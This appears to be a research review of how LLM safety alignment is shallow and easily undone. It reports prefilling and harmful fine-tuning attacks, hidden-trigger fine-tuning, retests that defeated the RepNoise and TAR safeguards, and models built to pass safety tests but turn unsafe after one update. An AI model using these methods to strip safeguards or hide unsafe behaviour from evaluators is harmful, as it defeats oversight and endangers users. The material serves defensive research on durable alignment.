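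A base model can appear safe if its answers start with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models have already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training can get most of its effect by making them start one.

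To see whether alignment training takes this shortcut, they compared aligned and base models one token at a time. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, fed these answers to both models, and measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

at each position $k$, where $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer so far. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

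In the extreme case, alignment would change only the first token, which decides between refusing and answering. For the made-up model that goes from refusing 20% of dangerous requests to refusing 90%, the whole divergence of 1.65 bits would then be at the first token. Given the first token of an answer, the models before and after alignment would assign the same probabilities to the rest.

Ordinary training data does little to extend alignment past the opening of a response. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF the model learns from its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever has a harmful opening to learn to recover from. An attacker can supply that opening. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time, and with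 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%.

Fine-tuning attacks also work on the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss at each token position. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first tokens, where the aligned model would normally begin a refusal, and the model's predictions also changed most there. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

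Harmless data can have a similar effect. Chat models have learned to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch also produces large gradients at the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the updates disturb the refusal openings too. Consistent with this explanation, ten training steps on a dataset of database queries raised the rate of harmful answers to 13.6%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 14.9%.

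### Two remedies and what they changed

The first remedy makes alignment deeper. Qi and colleagues wrote *safety recovery examples*, in which the response begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions, using this format half of the time. They also included ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other behaviour. Its divergence from the base model then stayed high much further into harmful answers. Attacks that prefilled five tokens succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%, and those that prefilled 40 tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57.0%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

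The second remedy leaves alignment shallow and protects the first tokens during later fine-tuning. It replaces the usual SFT loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the loss holds position $t$ near the aligned model. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model raises a token's probability above its aligned value. Once a token is ten times as probable as in the aligned model, the weight is 0.02 for $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 for $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

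They tested both remedies on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning. "Warm-up" means the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. The constrained runs also used warm-up.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard SFT | Standard SFT with warm-up | Constrained SFT with warm-up | Standard SFT after recovery examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
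| "Absolutely obedient" identity | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% | 80.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The constraint made a very large difference against deliberate attacks, but it needed warm-up to work well. Without warm-up, the harmful examples still brought the harm rate to 29.1%. On harmless data, warm-up alone cut the harm rate for the summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constraint made almost no further difference.

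Protecting the early tokens in particular seems to matter. With a uniform $\beta$ of 0.1, the harmful examples raised the rate to 86.2%. A uniform $\beta$ of 2 kept it at 0.5%, but the model then failed to learn from harmless data, scoring 2.1% on school mathematics instead of 37.4%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use a loss that protects the early tokens, but this would not protect downloadable weights, since attackers can choose their own loss.

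### Why training concentrates on the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace shallow alignment to the way models continue text. After "I cannot", a base model already gives high probability to the rest of a refusal, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. The paper proves that if the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction at that token is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

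This bound is informative only for probabilities above 87.5%, because below that it is weaker than a limit that holds for any prediction. In two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues say this supports a less strict version of their assumption, and argue that even 50% is high for one exact token of ordinary prose. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem describes a more predictable model than the ones they measured.

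The factor $S(1-S)$ explains shallow alignment better than the weights that Huang and colleagues connect it to. The factor is large while the outcome is open and small once it is settled. Calculating it from the figures for the Llama base model gives 0.215 before the answer starts and 0.021 after "I apologize, but I cannot", so a change at the first token can have about ten times as much effect as one after those words. The weight that Huang and colleagues' equation gives each position is the probability of the text before it. This is higher for short texts, but there are many more possible long texts, and the weights add up to one at every position, so they can't favour the opening.

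More recent work shows that alignment does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reorders the training data in DPO and finds that its measure of average unsafe-token suppression at positions 20 to 100 rises from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before it replies, and the trained model differs from the untrained one mostly around that decision. Both papers still treat shallow alignment as the normal result of standard training.

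A model's internal states can also contain information about harmfulness that its output doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The internal states at those tokens distinguish harmful from harmless text, and the distinction becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. The aligned model keeps writing even though it has the information it would need to stop.

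### Directions and weights inside the model

A model's internal state is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space controls refusal in many chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work supports a weaker form of the result. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that independently affect refusal, although each additional one had less effect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no part of the space reserved for safety. Directions that strongly affected harmful behaviour also strongly affected useful behaviour. A few directions can therefore control refusal without being specific to safety.

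Studies of weights have found similar results. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for safety but not for general ability. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the success rate of harmful requests to nearly 100%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that about 3 to 6% of neurons could account for over 90% of the safety that DPO had added.

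Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked whether such methods find the same region each time. They ran each method on ten safety datasets and divided the number of components found every time by the number found at least once, so a perfectly stable region would score 1. The two methods that Wei and colleagues used scored between 0.28 and 0.72, and between 0.15 and 0.37 after Li, Su and colleagues removed the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks. One method based on fine-tuning adapters scored 0.01 on one model.

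Li and colleagues conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that present methods can't find it reliably. But their measure is harsh. If each of the ten searches found a random 88% of the same pool of weights, the score would be only about 0.28. The lower scores for individual weights are therefore compatible with a real but blurry region, though the adapter result is not. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) still describes safety as depending on less than 1% of parameters, so the field has not settled on the weaker view.

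An experiment by Wei and colleagues is stronger evidence against the idea that safety is fragile *because* it sits in a few weights. They froze the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful requests succeeded 94% of the time with no weights frozen, 94% with 48% of all weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Fine-tuning evidently produced the same behaviour by changing other weights. Because the frozen weights kept their aligned values, the model had not simply returned to its pretrained weights. This doesn't refute elasticity, which concerns a model's outputs, but it makes the idea that weights literally spring back hard to maintain.

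Jain and colleagues argued in 2023, from small models trained on artificial tasks, that fine-tuning usually leaves earlier abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes when the model uses them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) supports part of this in six larger models. In one test, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could read the answer from the models' internal states, but the models used this information poorly when answering, and post-training made their answers worse on average. In another test, on whether negated statements are true, post-training fixed poor answers from several base models. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already had.

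However, the wrapper may not be near the output. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock traced the change in answers about authorship to weights in the early layers. The closest evidence about safety comes from Cao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness can still be read from a model's internal states while its refusals weaken.

### From a small change to resistance

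None of this shows that models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior. Alignment may change little because the task requires little change. A base model that can already continue a refusal only has to learn when to start one, and it would learn only that even if it had no tendency to revert.

A shallow change can also be stable, depending on how strongly later training acts on it. The effects of safety training were concentrated in the first tokens in Gemma, as in Llama, yet harmless fine-tuning with standard SFT raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. This may be because Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with a learning rate a quarter of Llama's. The constrained loss is more direct evidence, because it kept Llama's alignment largely intact under attack without making it any deeper.

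Shallowness should also speed up training in both directions. In the made-up example, the first token of a refusal has a loss of 2.3 bits under the base model, and the first token of an answer has a loss of 3.3 bits under the aligned model. In each case, most of the learning happens at that one token because the model already assigns high probability to the rest of the response. A model that is easy to unalign for this reason should also be easy to align, which is nearly the opposite of resistance.

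The fine-tuning attacks can also make a model more harmful than its base model. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 68.6% for its base model. Some of the difference may come from the base model's poorer answers, since the judge counted only the most harmful ones. But it looks more like the model was learning to comply from its new data than returning to its base model's behavior. Gemma, however, ended at 81.6%, slightly below its base model's 85.4%.

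The small size of the change fits elasticity in one respect. If an aligned model still agrees with its base model at most positions, a small dataset could be enough to undo the few differences. That would satisfy the formal definition of elasticity even if the model had no special tendency to revert.

Rebound is harder to explain with shallow alignment. Suppose longer safety training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99%, and all of the change is at the first token. The log-odds that an attacker has to reverse then grow from 2.2 to 4.6, while the push from each harmful example grows by only about a tenth. Undoing the alignment should therefore take more examples, but Ji and colleagues found that it took fewer. Training on recovery examples also had the opposite effect from rebound. The model that received this extra safety training lost less of its safety in all six fine-tuning tests. Its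 training differed in kind as well as amount, so this doesn't contradict the results of Ji and colleagues, but it does show that more safety training doesn't always make safety easier to remove.

The token-by-token method could separate these explanations if researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model as well as the aligned one. Qi and colleagues compared it only with the aligned one. If the model is pulled back towards pretraining, then after fine-tuning on harmless data with no preferred opening, its probability of starting a refusal should move close to the base model's and stay there. If the damage is only a side effect of large updates at the first tokens, that probability could settle at any value, and a slower start to training should prevent most of the change.

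## Whether the effect depends on metrics, data and training settings

Several of the results so far changed a lot when researchers varied something other than the model. A slower start to training prevented most of the damage from some harmless datasets, and matching the length of answers removed an apparent immunity to misalignment. Elasticity might therefore be partly a product of the metrics, data and settings that researchers chose.

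A search of arXiv found no papers that raise this objection directly against Ji and colleagues, though the search did not cover peer reviews, forums or the wider web. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment. They also leave for later work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity grows with the number of parameters, even though their conclusion reports that it does. The remaining evidence for the objection has to come from research on related questions.

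### How far a model has to fall

As the rebound experiment illustrated, a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points without being any easier to change. The choice of measure can also affect which of two models looks more fragile. In an invented example, model A has had more safety training than model B and refuses more dangerous requests. Both then train on harmful examples, and every 100 examples multiply A's refusal rate by 0.6 and B's by 0.5.

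| | Model A | Model B | Looks more fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate at the start | 90% | 60% | |
| Refusal rate after 100 examples | 54% | 30% | |
| Drop in percentage points | 36 | 30 | A |
| Drop as a share of the starting rate | 40% | 50% | B |
| Drop in log-odds | 2.04 | 1.25 | A |
| Examples needed to fall to 40% | 159 | 59 | B |

The right measure depends on the question. For choosing which model to release, the relevant measure is how often each model still refuses after tampering, and A refuses more often throughout. A test of Huang and colleagues' equation should use the log-odds, because the equation's forces act on them.

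*TamperTest*, a framework for comparing open models under attack, measures a model's behaviour throughout harmful fine-tuning instead of only before and after. It summarises the result as a single number, the "tamper resistance integral". Measuring throughout is an improvement, but a plain average of the measurements would still depend on the starting level. Over the first 100 examples, A's average refusal rate is 70% and B's is 43%, mostly because A started higher.

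No choice of measure can explain away the reversal that Ji and colleagues reported in the models' order. If A starts above B and ends below it, then for every increasing function $f$

$$f(A_{\text{start}}) - f(A_{\text{end}}) > f(B_{\text{start}}) - f(B_{\text{end}}).$$

A has then lost more in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of its starting rate, and it has reached a score that B has not. The KL measurements also hold up, because the models that started further from the fixed end point needed fewer examples to reach it.

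A reversal is still easy to misread where both curves have levelled off and lie close together. Compliance varied a lot with the random seed in Cao and colleagues' runs, so a gap of a few points between two final scores is weak evidence unless the comparison uses several seeds.

### Cut-offs and judges

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly only because researchers score them with coarse or all-or-nothing measures. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the argument, the same abilities improve smoothly on a continuous measure, though within a narrow range.

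Something similar can happen to alignment. Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 100, the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and any rating below 30 counts as misaligned. If training lowers the average rating from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The misalignment rate barely changes at first and then rises sharply, even though the average rating falls at a constant pace.

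A cut-off of this kind can't explain all the rebound results. Ji and colleagues report the same pattern for their film-review score and their safety score, and the safety score is an average rating with no cut-off. The KL measurements use neither a classifier nor a judge.

Research on emergent misalignment relies much more on cut-offs. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses the same alignment cut-off but requires at least 70 for coherence, so an answer rated 20 for alignment and 60 for coherence would count as misaligned only in Rao and colleagues' study. It also measures the model's average log-probability per token for a fixed misaligned response, minus the same average for an aligned one. This continuous measure can detect changes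 too small to alter a judge's verdict, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would write a misaligned response on its own.

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's ability, and a safety score may not distinguish this from a change in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) raises this problem for emergent misalignment and reports that coherence declined in every model it covers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 27% to 49%, and Qwen3-8B's from 7% to 36%. But training on single-letter answers had taught models to answer harmful requests with single letters too. The researchers checked one of the Qwen3-4B models and found that the judge had labelled many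 of these meaningless replies unsafe.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one set of requests and more on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in test settings also substantially affected safety scores. One such change was a different sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

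### The length and framing of the data

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, and their main finding about answer length concerns its reversal. The evidence is fairly narrow because it comes mainly from one model and one set of financial advice. Each misalignment rate is based on 50 answers to each of eight questions, and a standard test of compliance with harmful requests showed no strong signal.

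They also found that gradients were smaller when the model trained on safe advice than on risky advice, and took this as a possible sign that a post-trained model resists misalignment. Length could explain this result too. If these runs used the longer safe answers, each gradient was averaged over more tokens, which tends to make gradients smaller.

Answer length also affects how much data a given number of examples contains. The lowest ratio of unsafe to safe examples that Ji and colleagues report for Llama2-7B, 7%, would be 22% in tokens if the unsafe answers were three times as long as the safe ones. This would change how small the "small dataset" in the definition of elasticity is. It would not explain why the number of unsafe examples fell as safety training increased, because the unsafe examples came from the same dataset each time.

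How a prompt presents text can matter as much as what the text says. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps harmful answers fixed and varies how they appear in the model's context, without changing the model's weights. Presenting the answers as demonstrations of how to respond raised broad misalignment by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for sports advice. A test prompt that looks like a continuation of the training examples could therefore make a fine-tuned model seem more changed than it is.

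### Learning rate, batch size and similar choices

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

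| Fine-tuning data | Standard settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% |
| "Absolutely obedient" identity | 45.77% | 0% | 0% |

Tuning the training settings reduced unsafe answers by more than two thirds for Dolly and more than half for Alpaca. With 15,000 examples from the instruction dataset ORCA, the rate of unsafe answers was 0% without such tuning.

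Slower training might protect safety only because the model learns less. To address this, Kim and colleagues trained for longer when they used gentler settings, and they tested the models' general instruction-following on MT-Bench. After training on Dolly, the tuned model scored 4.89 and the standard one scored 4.46. But a chat model can already follow instructions before training on Dolly, so this score doesn't show how much of the new data it learned. The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues is more informative because four of its five tasks have answers that researchers can check. Accuracy generally kept rising over five passes through the data. Harmfulness usually rose in the first pass or two and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their starting levels.

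That recovery is some evidence against elasticity, because further training should not restore safety if it pulls a model back towards pretraining. It doesn't rule out such a pull, since the researchers measured harmful answers and not the distance from the base model. But it shows that a single measurement early in fine-tuning can overestimate the lasting damage.

Kim and colleagues explain their results by proposing that the aligned weights sit in a "safety basin", a region in which the model stays safe, and that large or erratic updates push the model out of it. As evidence, they added random noise to the weights and found that safety disappeared at a noise level where general performance was declining only slowly. Random noise doesn't point towards the pretrained weights, so safety can be fragile without any pull towards them.

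Weight averaging gave the best results, but the reason for this is less clear. At each step it computes

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\bar\theta_t$ the averaged ones. Kim and colleagues say this retains safety knowledge from the original model. With $\eta = 0.25$, the value that their comparison of settings pairs with the 2.70% result, the original weights make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the formula only shortens each step by a quarter. Smoother or smaller updates are a more likely explanation than a memory of the original weights.

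Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They derive limits on how much safety a model can keep while gaining a new capability under two fine-tuning strategies that take safety into account. The two positions are compatible because, even if some trade-off is unavoidable, poor settings can make a model lose far more safety than the trade-off requires.

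Nearly all of this concerns accidental loss. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues did not train models on openly harmful answers. Their closest case to an attack is the obedient identity, and even there the defender chose the settings, which a defender cannot do once the weights are public. Good settings also reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

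The objection from training settings therefore applies mainly to the broad version of elasticity, the claim that aligned models tend to revert under almost any further training. It has much less bearing on rebound, which Ji and colleagues tested with deliberately opposed data.

### Prompt templates

A prompt template is the fixed text that a developer puts around each user's message. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the choice of template can determine whether a fine-tuned model appears safe. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with either a plain template or one that included Meta's recommended safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful and safe. They tested every model with both templates on 400 harmful requests.

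| Template in training | Template in testing | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 0% | 6.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 18.08% | 33.5% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 1.08% | 30.0% |

The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three seeds. The model that had the safety prompt in both training and testing gave harmful answers most often. Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it for testing and use, which kept nearly all of the safety and most of the gain in mathematics. Stopping training early balanced the two less well. The approach also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate of harmful answers was 4.5% when the safety prompt was added only at test time and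 27% when it was also used in training.

Adding safety examples to the training data also helped, but mainly against requests that resembled those examples. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful demand. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, the model complied with 38 of them when trained without safety examples and 12 when trained with 2,483 of them. With the safety prompt only in testing, it complied with 5 without the safety examples and 4 with them.

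The third and last rows of the table describe models with the same training and the same weights, so any claim about how far such a model has "returned" has to specify the prompt. This pattern fits the kernel in Huang and colleagues' equation, since responses should change most on prompts that resemble the training prompts. It also suggests that tests of elasticity should compare the fine-tuned model with its base model under each template separately, because a base model might refuse more often when given a safety prompt.

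This protection, too, is against accidents. Lyu and colleagues assume that the model's owner means well and controls the template, and that outsiders can only send messages. An attacker who has the weights can use whichever template works best.

### Safeguards whose results changed on retesting

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two safeguards designed to survive deliberate fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model's internal states for harmful material to resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) suppresses knowledge that could help someone build weapons, then trains the model to withstand attempts to recover it. Its developers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

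Random variation alone was enough to change whether a safeguard appeared to work. The original RepNoise code presented the training data in a fixed order, so repeated runs gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they obtained, but at two learning rates the worst run left the model almost as harmful as an attack on the unprotected model did. They tested TAR with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. For each of the three attacks, the highest-scoring of five new runs exceeded 60%.

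Different training software and a different learning-rate schedule made the attacks more reliable. Even without an attack, scores depended on the scoring method. An early version of TAR scored close to 25% in the standard test format, which counts only the answer letter with the highest probability. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers interpret the full answers. A corrected version no longer showed this gap, but it often replied to harmless biology questions with nonsense, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% without the safeguard. In the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2025, Qi and colleagues caution against relying too much on such methods in their current state.

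More careful testing made these models look more fragile, while more careful training made the models of Kim and colleagues look less fragile. The results differ because a model's owner looks for settings that preserve safety, while an attacker looks for settings that remove it.

The two situations also require different statistics. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs only one. A claim that models tend to revert is about the average run, so reporting the best of five would exaggerate the tendency. The failure of RepNoise and TAR is strong evidence that an attacker can undo present safeguards, but only weak evidence about whether alignment would wear off by itself.

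### What would count against rebound

Ji and colleagues' results point in the same direction across five training algorithms and models from several developers, so rebound is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm or model. However, all the experiments used directly opposed data.

A good test would repeat the rebound experiment with the same amounts of safety training and answers of matched length, using several learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. Different settings could change how fast the scores fall, which would not weaken the claim. But if changing the learning rate also removed the reversal in the models' order, rebound would depend on the settings as well as the amount of alignment training.

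### Models that pass the same tests

One reply to the objection about measurement is that tests of behaviour can miss fragility as well as exaggerate it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based only on a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee that the model will stay aligned after an update.

In this analysis, a model counts as aligned if it never produces any of a set of forbidden input-output pairs. It is robust to a given dataset if it stays aligned after one gradient step on that dataset, whatever the size of the step. Under mild conditions, an aligned model isn't necessarily robust, and even unlimited queries can't establish that it is.

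The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take two successive linear layers, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, and an invertible matrix $A$. Then

$$(W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

so the new weights give exactly the same output for every input. But they respond differently to training. In the simplest case, the two layers are single numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$. One small gradient step on an input $x$ changes the output by an amount proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ this sum is 2, and with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ it is 100.01. Both models compute $f(x) = x$, yet the same step changes the second one 50 times as much. In a larger network, $A$ can also determine the direction of the change, so that a step on harmless data produces a chosen forbidden output. According to a short summary of the work, a hidden layer of width $h$ can conceal up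 to $h-1$ forbidden pairs in this way.

Bakman and colleagues tested whether real language models can behave like this by training Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to be safe at first but unsafe after one more training step on 32 harmless Alpaca instructions. On one set of harmful requests, the altered Llama gave safe answers 95.4% of the time before the step and 8.5% after it. The ordinary Llama's figures were 97.5% and 97.3%. A step on Dolly lowered the altered model's rate of safe answers to 22.3%, but a step on school mathematics left it at 92.3%.

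These results show that hidden fragility is possible, but not that it is common. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces it, and the ordinary models in their experiments hardly changed after a single step. The results also don't support a pull towards pretraining, because the altered models misbehaved in ways the researchers had trained into them.

The theorem weakens the KL evidence in one respect. KL divergence compares only the outputs of two models, so a model could have zero divergence from the base model and still respond differently to further training. Huang and colleagues found a priming effect, in which models with similar scores relearned at different speeds, and this may be a mild, naturally occurring case of the same problem.

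Another possible explanation for rebound is that longer safety training might make a model's weights more sensitive to *any* update, like those of the second model in the example above. Such a model would lose its alignment faster even if it had no tendency to return to the base model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by taking models trained on 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and giving each the same small update on unsafe answers and, separately, on unrelated text. If the model with more safety training changed more in both cases, general sensitivity would be the better explanation. If it changed more only when the update moved it towards the base model's behaviour, that would favour elasticity.

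## Putting alignment into pretraining

If models tend to return to their pretraining distribution, developers could try to change that distribution. Suppose the developer in the made-up example alters the pretraining text so that the base model refuses 70% of dangerous requests instead of 20%, and alignment training again raises the rate to 90%. If elasticity holds, a little further fine-tuning should lower the refusal rate only to about 70%, a much smaller drop than before. Safe behaviour learned in pretraining should also outlast the same behaviour added later. Several groups have now trained models this way, so these predictions can be checked against their results.

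### From labelled text to rewritten text

The idea is older than the elasticity claim. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pointed out that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate falsehoods and offensive comments, which later training then has to unlearn. They compared five pretraining objectives on three tasks. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the text and the language model learns

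$$p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1},\, c),$$

where $c$ is the score. Bad text stays in the training data with a low score, and the developer later asks the model for high-scoring text. This satisfied human preferences much better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and the models did as well as before on other tasks. But a better starting point is not necessarily a more durable one.

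In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful passages in the pretraining text to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and turned the worst passages into requests followed by refusals. They also scattered a marker through harmful text so that, when the model was in use, a search procedure could drop any continuation after which the model predicted the marker. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, summarise the result as a large improvement in robustness after harmless fine-tuning. Elasticity predicts this result, but the model might also keep refusing because it was trained on far more refusals.

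Sam and colleagues then varied when this treatment began. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One trained only on safe text, and the other three added the rewritten material to it at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the base models that added it at 20% or 60% were the safest. The one trained only on safe text was the least safe, so removing harmful text evidently doesn't teach a model to decline harmful requests.

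The results after fine-tuning on school mathematics are less clear. The abstract recommends starting at 20% to 60%, but the plotted results for these models are best at 0% or 20%. Early treatment had no obvious drawback. Average accuracy on seven capability tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% and was highest for the model treated from the start. Models treated earlier also refused fewer harmless requests.

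### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did worse on questions about the subject, and the effect was hard to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing it takes up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens, and ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. By contrast, Qi and colleagues removed most of a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on only 100 harmful examples.

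Filtering did not stop the models from using the information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Although 305 million tokens is a lot for a fine-tuning attack, it is only about 0.06% of the 500 billion tokens in the main pretraining stage.

Actively suppressing unwanted knowledge during pretraining may work better than only filtering it out of the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless test case. They filtered out medical text and also interleaved ordinary pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

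*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the usual explanation for such results. It argues, as Bakman and colleagues do in their proof, that models with the same outputs can respond differently to training. Leaving out a dataset keeps its specific information out of the weights, but it doesn't determine how fast the model can learn the subject or what related knowledge it can draw on. With little compute, the researchers reproduced the apparent resistance of a filtered model in an unfiltered one by changing its parameterisation. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for this effect.

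An attacker can also rewrite the weights in an equivalent form that learns faster, so the number of fine-tuning steps is an unreliable measure. The attacker would still have to supply any facts the model can't infer.

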